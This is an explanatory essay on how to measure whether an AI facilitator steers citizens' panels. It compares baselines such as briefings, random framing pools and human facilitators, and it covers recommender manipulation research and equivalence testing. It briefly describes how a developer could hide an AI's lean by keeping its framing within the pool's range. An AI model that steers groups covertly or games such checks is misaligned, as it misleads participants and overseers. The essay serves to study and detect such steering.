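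The default option also matters. Suppose the city now gives buses 40% of the budget. In one briefing, the panel sees this split and proposes changes; in another, it builds a budget from nothing. Both briefings could contain the same facts and the same number of arguments for each side, but the first would probably keep decisions closer to 40%. An AI that asks panels to start from nothing could then appear to steer them towards buses compared with the first briefing, but appear to have no influence compared with the second.

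Giving both sides equal space doesn't guarantee that their arguments will be equally persuasive either. The climate deliberation had balanced briefings and balanced panels of experts, but almost all the changes in opinion were towards doing more about climate change. The arguments for action may have been better, or the briefing may have presented them better, and counting the pros and cons can't show which.

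### Is the existing arrangement neutral?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument against treating existing arrangements as neutral in a 1987 article, *Lochner's Legacy*, named after a 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law limiting bakers' working hours. Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, summarises Sunstein as arguing that judges of that era saw markets under the common law as part of nature and used them as the baseline for judging state action, so a law that redistributed anything looked like interference. But courts and legislatures had made the rules of property and contract too, so leaving them alone was also a choice. Bernstein disputes Sunstein's history, but the point about baselines doesn't depend on how those judges reasoned.

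Sunstein (1993), in *The Partial Constitution*, extended the argument to contemporary law and included people's existing preferences, as well as their property, in the "status quo". The argument therefore applies to members' initial opinions as much as to a briefing that starts from this year's budget. For example, commuters may favour buses over parks because the city has neglected its parks for years. An experimenter who calls any move away from that preference "steering" has judged that the preference deserves protection.

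In *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, Bennett (1994) objects that Sunstein uses the idea too loosely and never explains what counts as a good enough reason for or against an existing arrangement. Bennett also notes that Sunstein defends private property, partly because people with secure expectations can plan and are protected from arbitrary state action. So even a critic of the status quo can have good reasons to keep a fixed starting point.

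Organisers can use a fixed briefing for a similar reason. Both sides can read the published text before the meeting, object to a sentence and get it changed. Every panel then sees the same words, and a journalist can check them a year later. Organisers can publish an AI facilitator's instructions and test it on practice discussions, but they can't know what it will write when a particular panel starts arguing. GPT-4o sent nearly 500 messages in the four-arm trial, and nobody could have reviewed any of them beforehand. Nobody can review a human facilitator's remarks in advance either.

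This is a strong argument for using the briefing as the baseline, but it doesn't make the briefing neutral. The comparison supports the claim that an AI moved groups away from where they would have ended up with a text that both sides had accepted. If the text leans towards buses, an AI that restores the balance will still be measured as steering towards parks. Saved transcripts reduce the facilitator's disadvantage because critics can inspect every message, but only after the panel has made its decision.

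### When an AI drafts the briefing

If an AI also drafts the briefing, the baseline may include some of its influence. Suppose panels give buses 53% after a human-written briefing and 55% after an AI-written one, while the AI-facilitated panels still average 56%. The facilitator's measured influence falls from 3 points to 1, although its behaviour hasn't changed. The risk is greatest when the same model writes the briefing and runs the discussion, because subtracting the baseline removes any lean the two share.

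Keeping a human-written briefing in the trial would reveal this. In the fullest design, which has four arms, participants get either an AI-written or a human-written briefing, then hold a discussion with or without an AI facilitator. The Finnish university trial has a similar structure, with the learning stage in place of the briefing.

A committee can review an AI's draft as it would a person's, but reviewers who start from a fluent draft may correct the text without noticing what it omits. This is a particular worry with language models, which tend to under-represent minority views in summaries. Each side could write down its main arguments before seeing the draft, then check that they all appear.

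The organisers also need to produce the text once, publish it and leave it unchanged. If a chatbot explains the issue differently to each panel or answers members' questions about the briefing, nobody can inspect all its explanations beforehand, and the baseline becomes a second AI treatment.

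## Comparing with a random draw of framings

With a fixed briefing, every group gets the question in the same words, so any slant in those words becomes part of the baseline. To avoid relying on one text, an organiser can collect many framings and draw one at random for each group. None of the trials described so far used this baseline. The closest worked-out version comes from research on recommender systems.

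### The random recommender

Carroll and colleagues wanted to separate the changes a recommender causes in people's preferences from those that would happen anyway. Their ideal comparison was a person who could look at everything on a platform and decide freely what to take an interest in. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they used a recommender that picks items at random. Because it has no strategy, it can't lead people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The researchers call the preference changes that happen with it "natural preference shifts".

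To measure how far another recommender departs from this, they value each item a person chose twice, once by the person's current preferences and once by the preferences that the same person would have had with the random recommender:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

Here xₜ is the item chosen at step t, uₜ is the person's preferences at that step, and vₜ is their preferences under the random recommender. The product xₜ·uₜ is the value of the item to the person, E is the average, and the sum runs over all steps. D is zero if people would have valued their choices just as much with the random recommender, and large if they like what they choose only because the recommender has changed their preferences.

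The table gives the totals for four simulated recommenders. The short-sighted ones optimize for immediate engagement, and the long-horizon ones optimize for engagement over the whole sequence. D is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same choices, valued by random-recommender preferences | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
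| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty has the highest engagement. Its second figure is negative because its users would, on balance, have disliked what they chose if they had held the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. Adding the penalty, which also counted departures from initial preferences, reduced the system's engagement by about 30% and almost eliminated D.

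Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that recommenders would do better by changing people. The results therefore don't show how much real recommenders manipulate anyone. The random recommender also changed the simulated users, so a random baseline can't be treated as one of no change. Users' preferences stayed fairly spread out under it, but drifted in the opposite direction from where the two unpenalised systems pushed them.

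In practice, a company would have to predict what people's preferences would have been with a recommender they never used. When Carroll and colleagues made this prediction with a model trained on past choices, they estimated D for the unpenalised long-horizon system at 3.53 instead of 8.58. The penalised system still ranked as better, but the estimate was too low by more than half. An experimenter can avoid having to make such predictions by running some groups with random framings and observing what they decide.

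Carroll and colleagues studied simulated individuals, each with a separate feed, and did not extend their method to group discussions. Extending it means replacing recommended items with framings, and preferences with the group's decision. The formula for D doesn't apply to groups, because a panel makes one decision instead of a long series of choices, but the simple subtraction used for the other baselines still works.

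### Drawing a framing for each group

A trial with this baseline could work as follows.

1. Collect framings before running any groups. For the bus-and-park budget, the organiser could ask a bus users' association, a parks charity, the city's finance office and some residents with no stake in the matter how they would put the question.
2. Remove duplicates by a written rule, for example that two framings count as one if they name the same considerations in the same order. The people who apply the rule shouldn't know how groups respond to each framing.
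3. Set the weights, meaning the chance that each framing has of coming up, and publish them with the pool.
4. Draw one framing per group with a random number generator. If the weights are equal, it helps to give each framing the same number of groups, so that luck in the draw doesn't shift the average.
5. Hold the facilitator's other behaviour fixed. The same model should invite speakers, keep time and sum up in both arms. In one arm it writes its own framing, and in the other it uses the one drawn.

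The last step is the hardest, because an AI also frames the question each time it sums up. If it returns to its own framing in the summaries, that framing will partly replace the drawn one in the baseline. An AI that pulled the random-framing panels halfway towards its own result would halve its measured influence. The experimenter can limit this by making the summaries in both arms repeat the opening question word for word, or by having the software quote members instead of letting the model paraphrase them.

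Holding everything else fixed also means that the comparison can detect only steering through the AI's framing. If the AI steers by calling on bus users more often than park users, it does so in both arms, and subtracting one arm's result from the other's removes the effect.

Suppose that the organiser ends up with four framings, and that panels respond to them like this:

| Framing | Average share for buses |
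|---|---|
| How much park space are we willing to lose in order to run more buses? | 48% |
| How should the city divide this money between buses and parks? | 50% |
| What would do most to help people get to work and school? | 58% |
| How can the city cut traffic and clean up its air? | 60% |

With a random draw, the organiser doesn't have to decide which question is neutral. The second question seems neutral, and if it were the baseline, the AI's 56% would amount to an influence of 6 points. But it mentions buses first and presents the matter as a division between two claimants rather than as a problem to solve. People who think the budget is about getting to work would call that a framing too.

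### The pool's average and the pool's range

With equal weights, the four framings average (48 + 50 + 58 + 60) / 4 = 54%. The AI's panels average 56%, so its influence relative to the pool is 2 points. In general:

influence relative to the pool = (average outcome with the AI's framing) − Σ (weight of each framing × average outcome with that framing)

A separate test is whether the AI's result falls outside the pool's range. Here the range is 48 to 60%, and the AI's 56% is well inside it. The city could have moved its panels much further by switching from one of these questions to another than by letting the AI put the question. If the four framings had instead given 53, 54, 54 and 55%, the average would still be 54% and the AI's influence still 2 points, but the AI would have moved panels further towards buses than any framing in the pool.

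The range test is weak when the pool is small. With a pool of four, an AI framing drawn from the same source as the pool would still have the highest or lowest of the five results two times in five. A result outside the pool's range is therefore little evidence that the AI's framing is unusual. With n framings in the pool, the chance is 2/(n + 1), so it takes a pool of 39 to bring it down to 5%.

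That calculation assumes that the experimenter knows each framing's true average. If the splits have a standard deviation of 10 points and each framing gets 25 panels, every average has a standard error of 2 points. The highest observed average will then tend to be too high and the lowest too low, so the range will look wider than it is and the AI will look more typical than it is.

Before recruiting anyone, the experimenter can also let the AI write its opening question a hundred times and sort the results by the framing in the pool that they most resemble. Suppose that 10 resemble the question about losing park space, 20 the question about dividing the money, 40 the one about work and school, and 30 the one about traffic and air. If panels respond to the AI's versions as they do to the originals, the expected share for buses is:

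0.1 × 48 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 58 + 0.3 × 60 = 56%

This would explain the full 2 points. The AI would be using the same framings as everyone else, but choosing those that favour buses more often than an even draw does. The check takes almost no effort and shows where a lean might come from. It can't replace the trial, though, because small changes in wording may matter more than the sorting accounts for.

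### Who fills the pool

The measured influence depends heavily on which framings are in the pool. Suppose two more people send in the questions "How can we reduce congestion and pollution?" and "What would give us emptier roads and cleaner air?" These are near-copies of the last framing, and each gives 60%. The average is now (48 + 50 + 58 + 60 + 60 + 60) / 6 = 56%, so the AI's measured influence falls to zero, although neither the AI nor its panels have changed. If the two had been near-copies of the first framing instead, the average would have been 52% and the AI's measured influence 4 points.

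Removing duplicates solves this case because the three questions about traffic and air are clearly the same. Other cases are harder to judge. The questions about getting to work and about traffic both present the budget as a transport problem, so the organiser could reasonably count them as one framing or two. Merging them into one framing with an average of 59% lowers the pool's average to (48 + 50 + 59) / 3 = 52.3% and raises the AI's influence to 3.7 points.

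Carroll and colleagues' random recommender has the same weakness. It shows content in proportion to what the platform holds, so if half the videos are about football, half of what shapes people's "natural" preferences is football. Uploading near-copies of a video therefore changes which preferences count as natural.

No calculation can produce the right weights, but an experimenter can show how much they matter. Depending on the weights given to the four framings, the pool's average can be anywhere from 48 to 60%, so the AI's influence can range from +8 to −4 points. If the AI's panels had averaged 62%, its influence would have been at least +2 points whatever the weights. The range test therefore also shows whether the direction of steering depends on the weights, because it doesn't when the AI's average is outside the range. Publishing the average for each framing lets critics apply the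 weights they prefer.

Some framings may be missing from the pool. Blue and Dale (2016), in *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*, point out that most media coverage of the subject presents it either as a technical problem that science and markets can solve or as a hoax. Accounts that treat climate change as a matter of justice, or of water and food, are much less familiar. A pool gathered from newspapers would repeat the two well-known framings many times and might omit the others. Asking people outside the usual institutions for framings is therefore as important as removing duplicates.

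Framing also determines what a group gets to decide. Blue and Dale took part in a research project that ran two face-to-face citizens' panels in Alberta, Canada. One dealt with energy and cutting emissions, the other with water and adapting to a changing climate. Both were about climate change, but rewording their questions would hardly have led them to the same recommendations. In the bus example, the pool of framings can't include "Should the city spend this money or cut taxes?", because panels that answered it would not produce a comparable share for buses. A random draw varies the wording but, like a briefing, keeps to the organiser's list of options.

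### Do framings survive a discussion?

This baseline is useful only if framings affect what people choose. In the best-known demonstration that they do, published by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman in 1981, people chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the safer response was described as saving 200 lives, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the same response was described as letting 400 people die.

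People in that experiment answered alone, and discussion can weaken the effect. Druckman and Nelson (2003) had people read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the power of special interests. The article influenced the opinions of people who had no discussion and of those who talked only with others who had read the same one. In groups that mixed readers of the two articles, the influence disappeared. In *Psychological Phenomena in Democratic Deliberation* (2022), Richards, Morrell and colleagues conclude from this experiment and a later one by Druckman that discussion can neutralise framings, but not if everyone has seen the same one.

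An AI that posts in a shared chat gives everyone the same framing, so discussion alone may not correct it. Drawing one framing per group reproduces this, so it is a fair comparison for the AI. If each member were given a separately drawn framing instead, the members would bring several views of the question to the discussion, and the groups' decisions might cluster around 54%. The AI's 56% could then be unusual, even though the pool and the weights were the same.

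Calvert and Warren argued in 2014 that a well-designed citizens' forum can help people notice and question the framing they have been given. They did not test this in an experiment, but their argument suggests a use for the pool of framings beyond measurement. An organiser worried about framing could show every panel all four questions and ask which considerations each one leaves out. These groups would be a more demanding baseline than groups given one random framing, because they would have some protection against being steered by any single question.

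### Rotating names on a ballot

Election officials already use chance to deal with a simple framing effect. Candidates tend to gain a little from being first on the ballot. Miller and Krosnick's 1998 study of elections in Ohio, where the order of names varied between precincts, detected an order effect in almost half of the races, averaging about 2.5 percentage points. California orders names by a randomly drawn alphabet. In statewide races, it then rotates the list by one place from each State Assembly district to the next, so different candidates come first in different districts.

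Rotating the order of candidates on ballots is a good precedent for using a fair procedure instead of arguing about which order is neutral. It works well because officials can list every possible position and give each candidate an equal share of them, but nobody has a complete list of framings to rotate through. Rotation can fail even for ballots, as in California's 2003 recall election, which had 135 candidates and only 80 districts, so at least 55 candidates were never listed first.

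Rotation also relies on adding up the results. A candidate who gains 2.5 points in one district loses the advantage in the next, and the statewide total roughly evens out. Rotating framings or facilitators does little for a city that convenes only one panel, which would split the budget somewhere near 48% or near 60% depending on luck. Random framings can therefore be a sensible baseline for judging an AI over many panels but a poor way to run a single panel, where it would be better to present all the framings and randomize only their order.

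### A bot that introduces arguments at random

The two trials in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* come closest to a random draw in a real discussion. British participants, 1,786 in July 2024 and 2,611 in December 2024, spent ten minutes in groups of four or five discussing whether AI should be used in healthcare. The researchers built the pool of arguments by asking 66 European experts from politics, academia and civil society for their views and extracting a list of distinct arguments.

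After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the chat with the list, picked an argument that nobody had raised, and posted it with a short explanation. Each post began "Have you considered" and did not ask anyone to respond. The bot, named Alex, looked like an ordinary participant in some arms and was labelled a moderator in others. The second trial added arms in which it was disclosed as an AI. Control groups had no bot.

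In the first trial, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 distinct arguments and control groups raised 14.7, not counting the bot's own messages. In the second, the averages were 16.2 to 17.4 with the bot, depending on its label, and 15.4 without it. The bot put forward three arguments, and the gain was about one to two per group. Some of that gain may come from members simply replying to the bot, while in other cases an argument seems to have prompted new ideas.

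The effect was reliable when the bot appeared as a moderator, with or without the AI label. When it appeared as an ordinary participant, there was a positive effect in the first trial but none in the second. Participation was no more balanced with the bot than without it. In the second trial, members of groups with the bot felt people had less opportunity to contribute, and in most arms they rated the discussion as less representative of different views. The researchers suggest that the arguments sometimes interrupted the discussion, and that their list of arguments left out fringe opinions.

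These trials show that software can introduce randomly chosen content into a live discussion and that people take it up. They can't show steering, because the main outcomes were arguments, participation and perceptions rather than a group decision. They also don't provide a random-framing baseline, because they compared groups that had a bot with groups that didn't. To test whether an AI's choice of argument steers a group, an experimenter would need a bot in both arms, with the argument chosen by the AI in one and at random in the other, followed by a vote in each.

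The draw was also uneven, because the bot chose only from arguments the group had not yet raised. Suppose a list has ten arguments for buses and ten for parks, and a group has already raised eight for buses and two for parks. Eight of the ten remaining arguments favour parks, so the next one has an 80% chance of favouring parks. Such a bot tends to push against whichever side has raised more arguments. This balancing may be a good way to run a discussion, but it pushes each group in a predictable direction.

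Another problem is that the bot's prompt told the language model to pick one of the missing arguments randomly. Language models asked for a random item from a list tend to favour some items over others. A trial that uses a random draw as its standard of neutrality should make the draw with ordinary code, or the model's biases could affect the baseline.

### Is chance neutral?

Using this baseline assumes that a framing is neutral if nobody intended its effect, or if every framing had an equal chance of being drawn. These are separate assumptions, and neither is obviously true.

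A random draw of framings is an appealing comparison because it has no aim. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat an AI system as having intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, which a random draw does not do. But they also note that an AI with random settings, before any training, could behave in a highly manipulative way by accident, although the chance is extremely small. The chance is much higher with a pool of framings. If one question in four is loaded, about a quarter of the panels will get a loaded question, and it will affect them as much as if someone had chosen it deliberately.

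The lottery guarantees that nobody picks the framing for a particular panel with the result in mind. This helps if the organiser suspects that the client, or the company that built the AI, wants a certain answer. However, people can still favour a result when they choose which framings go into the pool.

Drawing framings with equal probability doesn't make the draw fair to the options. If three out of four framings favour buses, the draw favours buses. Equal weights also give an absurd framing as much influence as a sensible one. If one of five framings on climate policy calls the subject a hoax, a fifth of the groups would start from that framing. Their decisions would lower the baseline support for climate action, so an AI that merely left the hoax framing out would appear to steer groups towards climate action.

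An organiser can respond with an entry rule, for example that a framing must make no false statement and that people on at least one side must be willing to use it in public. This would exclude the hoax and keep most honest disagreements. But somebody has to apply the rule, and the obvious choice is a committee like the one that approves a briefing, with the same blind spots. The random draw then makes the organiser less dependent on any one text, but still dependent on a committee.

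An AI can also favour one side while staying within the pool's range. If it always used the question about traffic and air, its panels would average 60%, which is no higher than the pool's highest result. Comparing it with the pool's average would show an influence of 6 points. A developer who wanted to hide a lean could aim for a lower figure, such as 56%, and argue that any reasonable person might have put the question that way. This would be true of each panel taken separately, but the lean would still add up over hundreds of panels. The difference from the average therefore matters even when the AI is well inside the range.

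The main argument for a random draw is that the alternatives also depend on somebody's choice of words, usually a single choice, and a pool of framings at least makes that choice visible. When the four framings give results from 48 to 60%, the organiser learns that wording alone can move this decision by 12 points, which a trial with only one briefing could not show.

### Welcome and unwelcome changes

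Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, raise a more basic objection to Carroll and colleagues' penalty. They call the reasoning behind it promising but the execution lacking, because the way people change with random recommendations isn't necessarily the way they ought to change. Some people are glad that a recommender changed their tastes. A causal comparison can show that the recommender was responsible, but not whether the change was welcome.

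Ashton and Franklin say that we need to know people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, to make this distinction. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. A system that gradually taught this person to enjoy mushrooms would be far from the random baseline, but the person would welcome the change. People also care about how they change, and may accept learning from experience but object to outside pressure. The researchers suggest that a recommender could tell users what effect an item is likely to have and ask for their consent, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers before they watch.

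The objection applies to panels as well. Suppose the AI's panels gave buses 2 points more than the pool's average because the AI asked how people without cars get to hospital. Members might say afterwards that the question was what they needed to think about, or they might feel, after seeing the four framings in the pool, that the AI had pushed them. The subtraction gives 2 points in both cases.

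This limit applies to every causal baseline, including a human facilitator, a briefing or no AI, so it isn't a reason to drop the random draw in particular. Carroll and colleagues also claim less for their measure than the objection suggests. They present the random recommender as one of several changes that we have some reason to trust, expect the measure to penalise some harmless systems, and treat a large distance as a reason to investigate further. An organiser can likewise use a difference from the pool to decide where to look, and then draw on the members' own judgement.

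An experimenter could collect that judgement without much extra work. Before the discussion, members could say which kinds of influence they would accept from a facilitator, such as reminding them of a group they had overlooked. After the decision, they could read all the framings in the pool and revise the split if they wished. If the AI's panels moved back from 56% to 54%, its framing had probably moved them further than they wanted. If they stayed at 56%, they may have endorsed the change, or they may just have been reluctant to reopen a settled question. Giving the random-framing panels the same chance to revise would help distinguish these explanations, because they would feel the same reluctance.

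Meta-preferences also have problems as a standard. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system might first change people's meta-preferences and then have their approval for everything that follows. They also write about individual users, who can each accept or refuse a change, whereas a panel has to choose one split. If three members are glad that the AI brought up people without cars and two feel that it pushed them, we still can't tell whether the panel's shift was welcome, even if we know what each member wanted.

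## How the verdict on steering changes with the baseline

Suppose the city runs one large trial of the bus-and-park question that includes every baseline, with new panels whose averages differ from those in the earlier examples. Panels with the AI facilitator give buses 56% of the budget on average. Whether that result shows steering depends on which baseline it is compared with.

| Baseline | Average share for buses | AI minus baseline | Verdict from this comparison alone |
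|---|---|---|---|
| Panels with no AI and no facilitator | 50% | +6 points | The AI steers towards buses |
| Panels with a human facilitator | 57% | −1 point | The AI steers slightly towards parks, if at all |
| People who read the briefing and vote without discussion | 46% | +10 points | The AI steers strongly towards buses |
| Panels with a framing drawn from the pool | 54% (single framings: 48 to 60%) | +2 points | The AI leans slightly towards buses, within the pool's range |

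All four differences can be correct at once, and an honest newspaper could print any of them.

### Where the points come from

As in the earlier bus example, the gap between two baselines links the differences from them. For the unaided and human-facilitated panels, this gives:

56 − 50 = (56 − 57) + (57 − 50), or +6 = −1 + 7

Human facilitation moves panels 7 points towards buses, and using the AI instead of a person takes back 1 point. The comparison with the briefing splits up in the same way:

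56 − 46 = (56 − 50) + (50 − 46), or +10 = +6 + 4

Here 4 points come from letting people discuss the briefing without help, and 6 from adding the AI.

The framing pool divides the 6 points differently. In that arm, the AI still runs the discussion but uses a framing drawn at random instead of its own. Those panels give buses 4 points more than the unaided ones, which includes any effect of replacing the question the unaided panels started from. The AI's own framing adds the last 2 points, so a third of its influence seems to come from how it puts the question. This is compatible with the AI's panels ending up close to the human-facilitated ones, because human facilitators frame questions too, and their framings may favour buses just as much.

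The subtraction shows how far apart the arms ended up, but not what caused the difference. The human facilitators may have drawn out quiet bus users, while the AI may have kept returning to traffic and clean air. To find out, an experimenter would need arms that each leave out one part of the facilitation.

### What each side would call steering

A parks charity complaining to the council about the result would probably cite the 10-point difference from the briefing, since both sides approved the briefing and people who read it gave buses only 46%. A supporter of citizens' panels would subtract 4 of those points, because residents persuading one another is the reason for holding a panel, leaving 6. The company that sells the AI would subtract another 7 as the ordinary influence of a facilitator. That leaves −1, so the bus users' association could then complain that the AI had reduced the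 share for buses by a point.

Someone who distrusts facilitation in general would count the 7 points as steering by the human facilitators and would object to their steering slightly more than to the AI's.

These people agree on every average in the table. Running more panels would make the averages more precise but wouldn't settle which baseline to subtract. For a practical decision, the relevant figure depends on what the city would otherwise have done: −1 if it would have hired facilitators, +6 if it would have left the panels alone, and +10 if it would have posted the briefing to residents with a ballot paper.

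Real data can produce the same kind of disagreement. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans chatted one-to-one with one of six language models. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, while a control group talked about travel. To test whether the chats polarised people, the researchers measured the spread of opinions on a scale from 0 to 10.

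On proposals about American politics, the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 during the study. Across all the proposals, the rise was larger than chance would easily explain, but not significantly larger than the control group's (p = 0.07). In the original polls, where people discussed the same proposals with one another, the standard deviation fell by 0.13. The models therefore look polarising in a before-and-after comparison, but the comparison with the control group is inconclusive. Compared with human deliberation, the models also look polarising, since opinions spread out in the study and converged in the polls. This last comparison is the weakest, because the polls took place between 2019 and 2023 with different participants, who also had briefings and experts.

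### When two baselines give opposite signs

Two baselines give steering effects with opposite signs exactly when the AI's average lies between them. In the example, the AI's average is 56, so it favours buses compared with unaided panels (50) but favours parks compared with human-facilitated panels (57).

This happens only when the two baselines differ and the AI moves panels from one towards the other without reaching it. If human facilitation has any effect, an AI that does a weaker version of what human facilitators do will always meet both conditions, even if its behaviour is consistent and ordinary.

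Before testing any AI, the organiser can work out which results would make the verdict depend on the baseline. The four baselines here are 46, 50, 54 and 57%. An AI whose panels average between 46 and 57% will appear to steer in one direction when compared with some baselines and in the opposite direction when compared with others. If the average is below 46% or above 57%, the direction is the same for all four.

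A reversal in the data may also be due to chance, and this could be true of the one in the four-arm trial of GPT-4o. Claiming a real reversal requires evidence that both differences are real.

### Adding the margins of error

Suppose each arm has 40 panels and the splits within an arm have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of a difference between two arms is 10 × √(1/40 + 1/40) = 2.24 points, so the 95% interval extends about 4.4 points either side of the estimate. For simplicity, assume that the average for people who only read the briefing is equally precise.

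The AI-facilitated panels differed from unaided panels by +6 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.4, so the difference is distinguishable from zero. The difference of +10 from panels given the briefing is even more clearly so. The difference from panels with human facilitators was −1, with an interval from −5.4 to +3.4, so the data are compatible with the AI moving panels about 5 points further towards parks than human facilitators do, or about 3 points further towards buses. The difference of +2 from the framing pool is also compatible with zero.

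The trial therefore hasn't established a reversal. With 40 panels per arm, the AI's average would have to fall between the two baselines and at least 4.4 points from each, which would put the baselines about 9 points apart.

An error in the human-facilitated average also shifts both parts of the split, in opposite directions. If the human-facilitated panels happened to contain unusually keen bus users, and the true average was 55% instead of 57%, the total of +6 would divide into +5 and +1 instead of +7 and −1. The AI would then appear to steer groups towards buses slightly more than human facilitators do.

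These intervals ignore differences between facilitators, which can be large or small, as the experiments in São Tomé and Tanzania suggest. Suppose four people each ran ten of the human-facilitated panels, and that facilitators' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 4 points. Moerbeek (2018), in *Cost-efficient designs for three-arm trials with treatment delivered by health professionals*, gives a formula for the equivalent problem in medicine, where a few therapists each treat many patients. Applied to the human arm, it is:

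variance of the arm's average = facilitator variance / number of facilitators + panel variance / number of panels

This gives 16/4 + 100/40 = 6.5. The AI arm adds 100/40 = 2.5, for a total variance of 9 and a standard error of 3. The 95% interval around the estimate of −1 widens to about 5.9 points either side, from −6.9 to +4.9.

Even that is optimistic, because four people are too few to estimate well how much facilitators vary. Applying the correction for unequal variances in Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017) to the four facilitators' averages gives about 7.4 points either side. Researchers can easily overlook differences between facilitators. In Moerbeek's main example, a trial of treatments for social phobia, four psychologists delivered all the cognitive therapy, and the published analysis didn't mention any adjustment for differences between them.

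The framing pool has a similar problem. The interval for the +2 stays at 4.4 points either side if the organiser cares only about the four framings in the pool. If those four are treated as a sample of all the ways people might have put the question, the differences between them add uncertainty, and the interval widens to about 7.2 points either side.

### What it takes to show equivalence

The company could describe the −1 as "no significant difference from human facilitators". Many readers would take this to mean that the AI doesn't steer, even though a trial can miss a real difference if the trial is too small or its results vary too much.

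Li and colleagues found that the total amount of opinion change didn't differ significantly between the arms of their self-reflection chatbot trial (p-values of 0.43 or more). They take this to suggest that the AI "does not systematically steer or over-influence participants". But a large p-value doesn't show how big a difference the trial could have missed. The average size of a change also leaves out its direction, so two arms would get the same score if everyone in one moved half a point towards a policy and everyone in the other moved half a point away from it. Li and colleagues also report that the direction of change didn't differ between arms, but that finding doesn't show how big a difference could have been missed either.

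The right test here is an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is too small to count as meaningful steering. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests. The experimenter first sets an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would count as meaningful steering. With a margin of 3 points, one test checks whether the data rule out the AI favouring buses by 3 points or more, and the other checks the same for parks. If both pass at the 5% level, the experimenter can claim equivalence. Equivalently, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −3 and +3.

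If we again ignore differences between facilitators, the 90% interval for the difference of −1 point runs from −4.7 to +2.7. It includes zero but extends beyond the margin on the parks side, so the trial has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. It had no realistic chance of showing equivalence, because with 40 panels per arm the interval extends about 3.7 points either side of the estimate. Even if the measured difference had been zero, the interval would have extended beyond the margin.

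Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, gives an approximate formula for the number needed. For equal arms and no true difference, it is:

panels per arm = 2 × SD² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

The first number in the brackets sets each test at the 5% level, and the second gives an 80% chance of success. With a standard deviation of 10 and a margin of 3 points, each arm needs about 190 panels, nearly three times as many as each arm of the GPT-4o trial had. A margin of 5 points would need only about 70. If the AI really favoured parks by 1 point, a margin of 3 would need about 310, because the true difference would be closer to the edge of the margin.

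The 190 panels are also enough only if all human facilitators have the same effect. If a study used only four facilitators, and their averages had a standard deviation of 4 points, no number of panels would be enough. The mean of the four would have a standard error of at least 4/√4 = 2 points as an estimate for facilitators in general, so the 90% interval would extend at least 1.645 × 2 = 3.3 points either side, which is wider than the margin.

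The table shows how the number of facilitators affects the trial, assuming they share the panels equally. The figures use the normal approximation, so they are somewhat too favourable when there are only a few facilitators.

| Facilitators in the human arm | 95% interval with 40 panels per arm | Panels per arm for equivalence within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±5.9 points | No number is enough |
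| 8 | ±5.2 points | No number is enough |
| 20 | ±4.7 points | About 800 |
| 40 | ±4.6 points | About 310 |
| A different one for every panel | ±4.6 points | About 210 |

Giving each human-facilitated panel its own facilitator requires only about 20 more panels per arm than would be needed if facilitators didn't differ at all. Alsobay and colleagues did this with volunteers. It is harder with professionals, since each would have to be hired and briefed for a single panel.

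Medical researchers face the same limit when they can recruit more patients but not more clinics. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, describe a planned trial of support for breastfeeding mothers with 20 midwifery teams per arm. The planners wanted to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. If mothers under the same team were as similar as the upper estimate, the planners could not have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of less than about 12 percentage points, however many mothers they recruited.

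Therapy researchers can sometimes have every therapist deliver every treatment, so that differences between therapists largely cancel out. *Orthogonal Factorial Designs for Trials of Therapist-Delivered Interventions* discusses this option. It doesn't work when an AI replaces the facilitator, because nobody can deliver both treatments. It could work for comparing the same facilitators with and without an AI assistant.

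Four facilitators are enough in one case, when the city employs only those four and only wants to know whether the AI would match them. Their differences from other facilitators then don't matter, and about 190 panels per arm will do.

### Equivalent to humans and still steering

Even a successful equivalence test against human facilitators would not show that the AI has no effect on panels' decisions, because the AI and the human facilitators could both be shifting them by the same amount.

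*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example, although it covers written messages rather than facilitation. In late 2022, Americans read either a message supporting a public smoking ban, written by an early GPT model or a layperson, or a neutral text on an unrelated topic. On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the ban was 3.62 points higher after the AI's message than after the neutral text, and 3.36 points higher after the layperson's. The difference between the AI's and the layperson's messages was 0.26 points, with a 95% interval from −1.60 to 2.12.

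That corresponds to a 90% interval from about −1.3 to 1.8, so the two kinds of message would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. Yet both were meant to change people's minds, and both did, which the experiment could not have detected without the neutral text.

Drug trials can have a similar problem when they compare a new drug only with an established one. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that finding the new drug no worse can mean that both drugs work or that neither does. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, warns that an established drug may perform badly in a particular trial, which would make an ineffective new drug look just as good. Some researchers therefore add a placebo arm. *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority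 trials* sets out separate tests of the new drug against the placebo and against the established drug.

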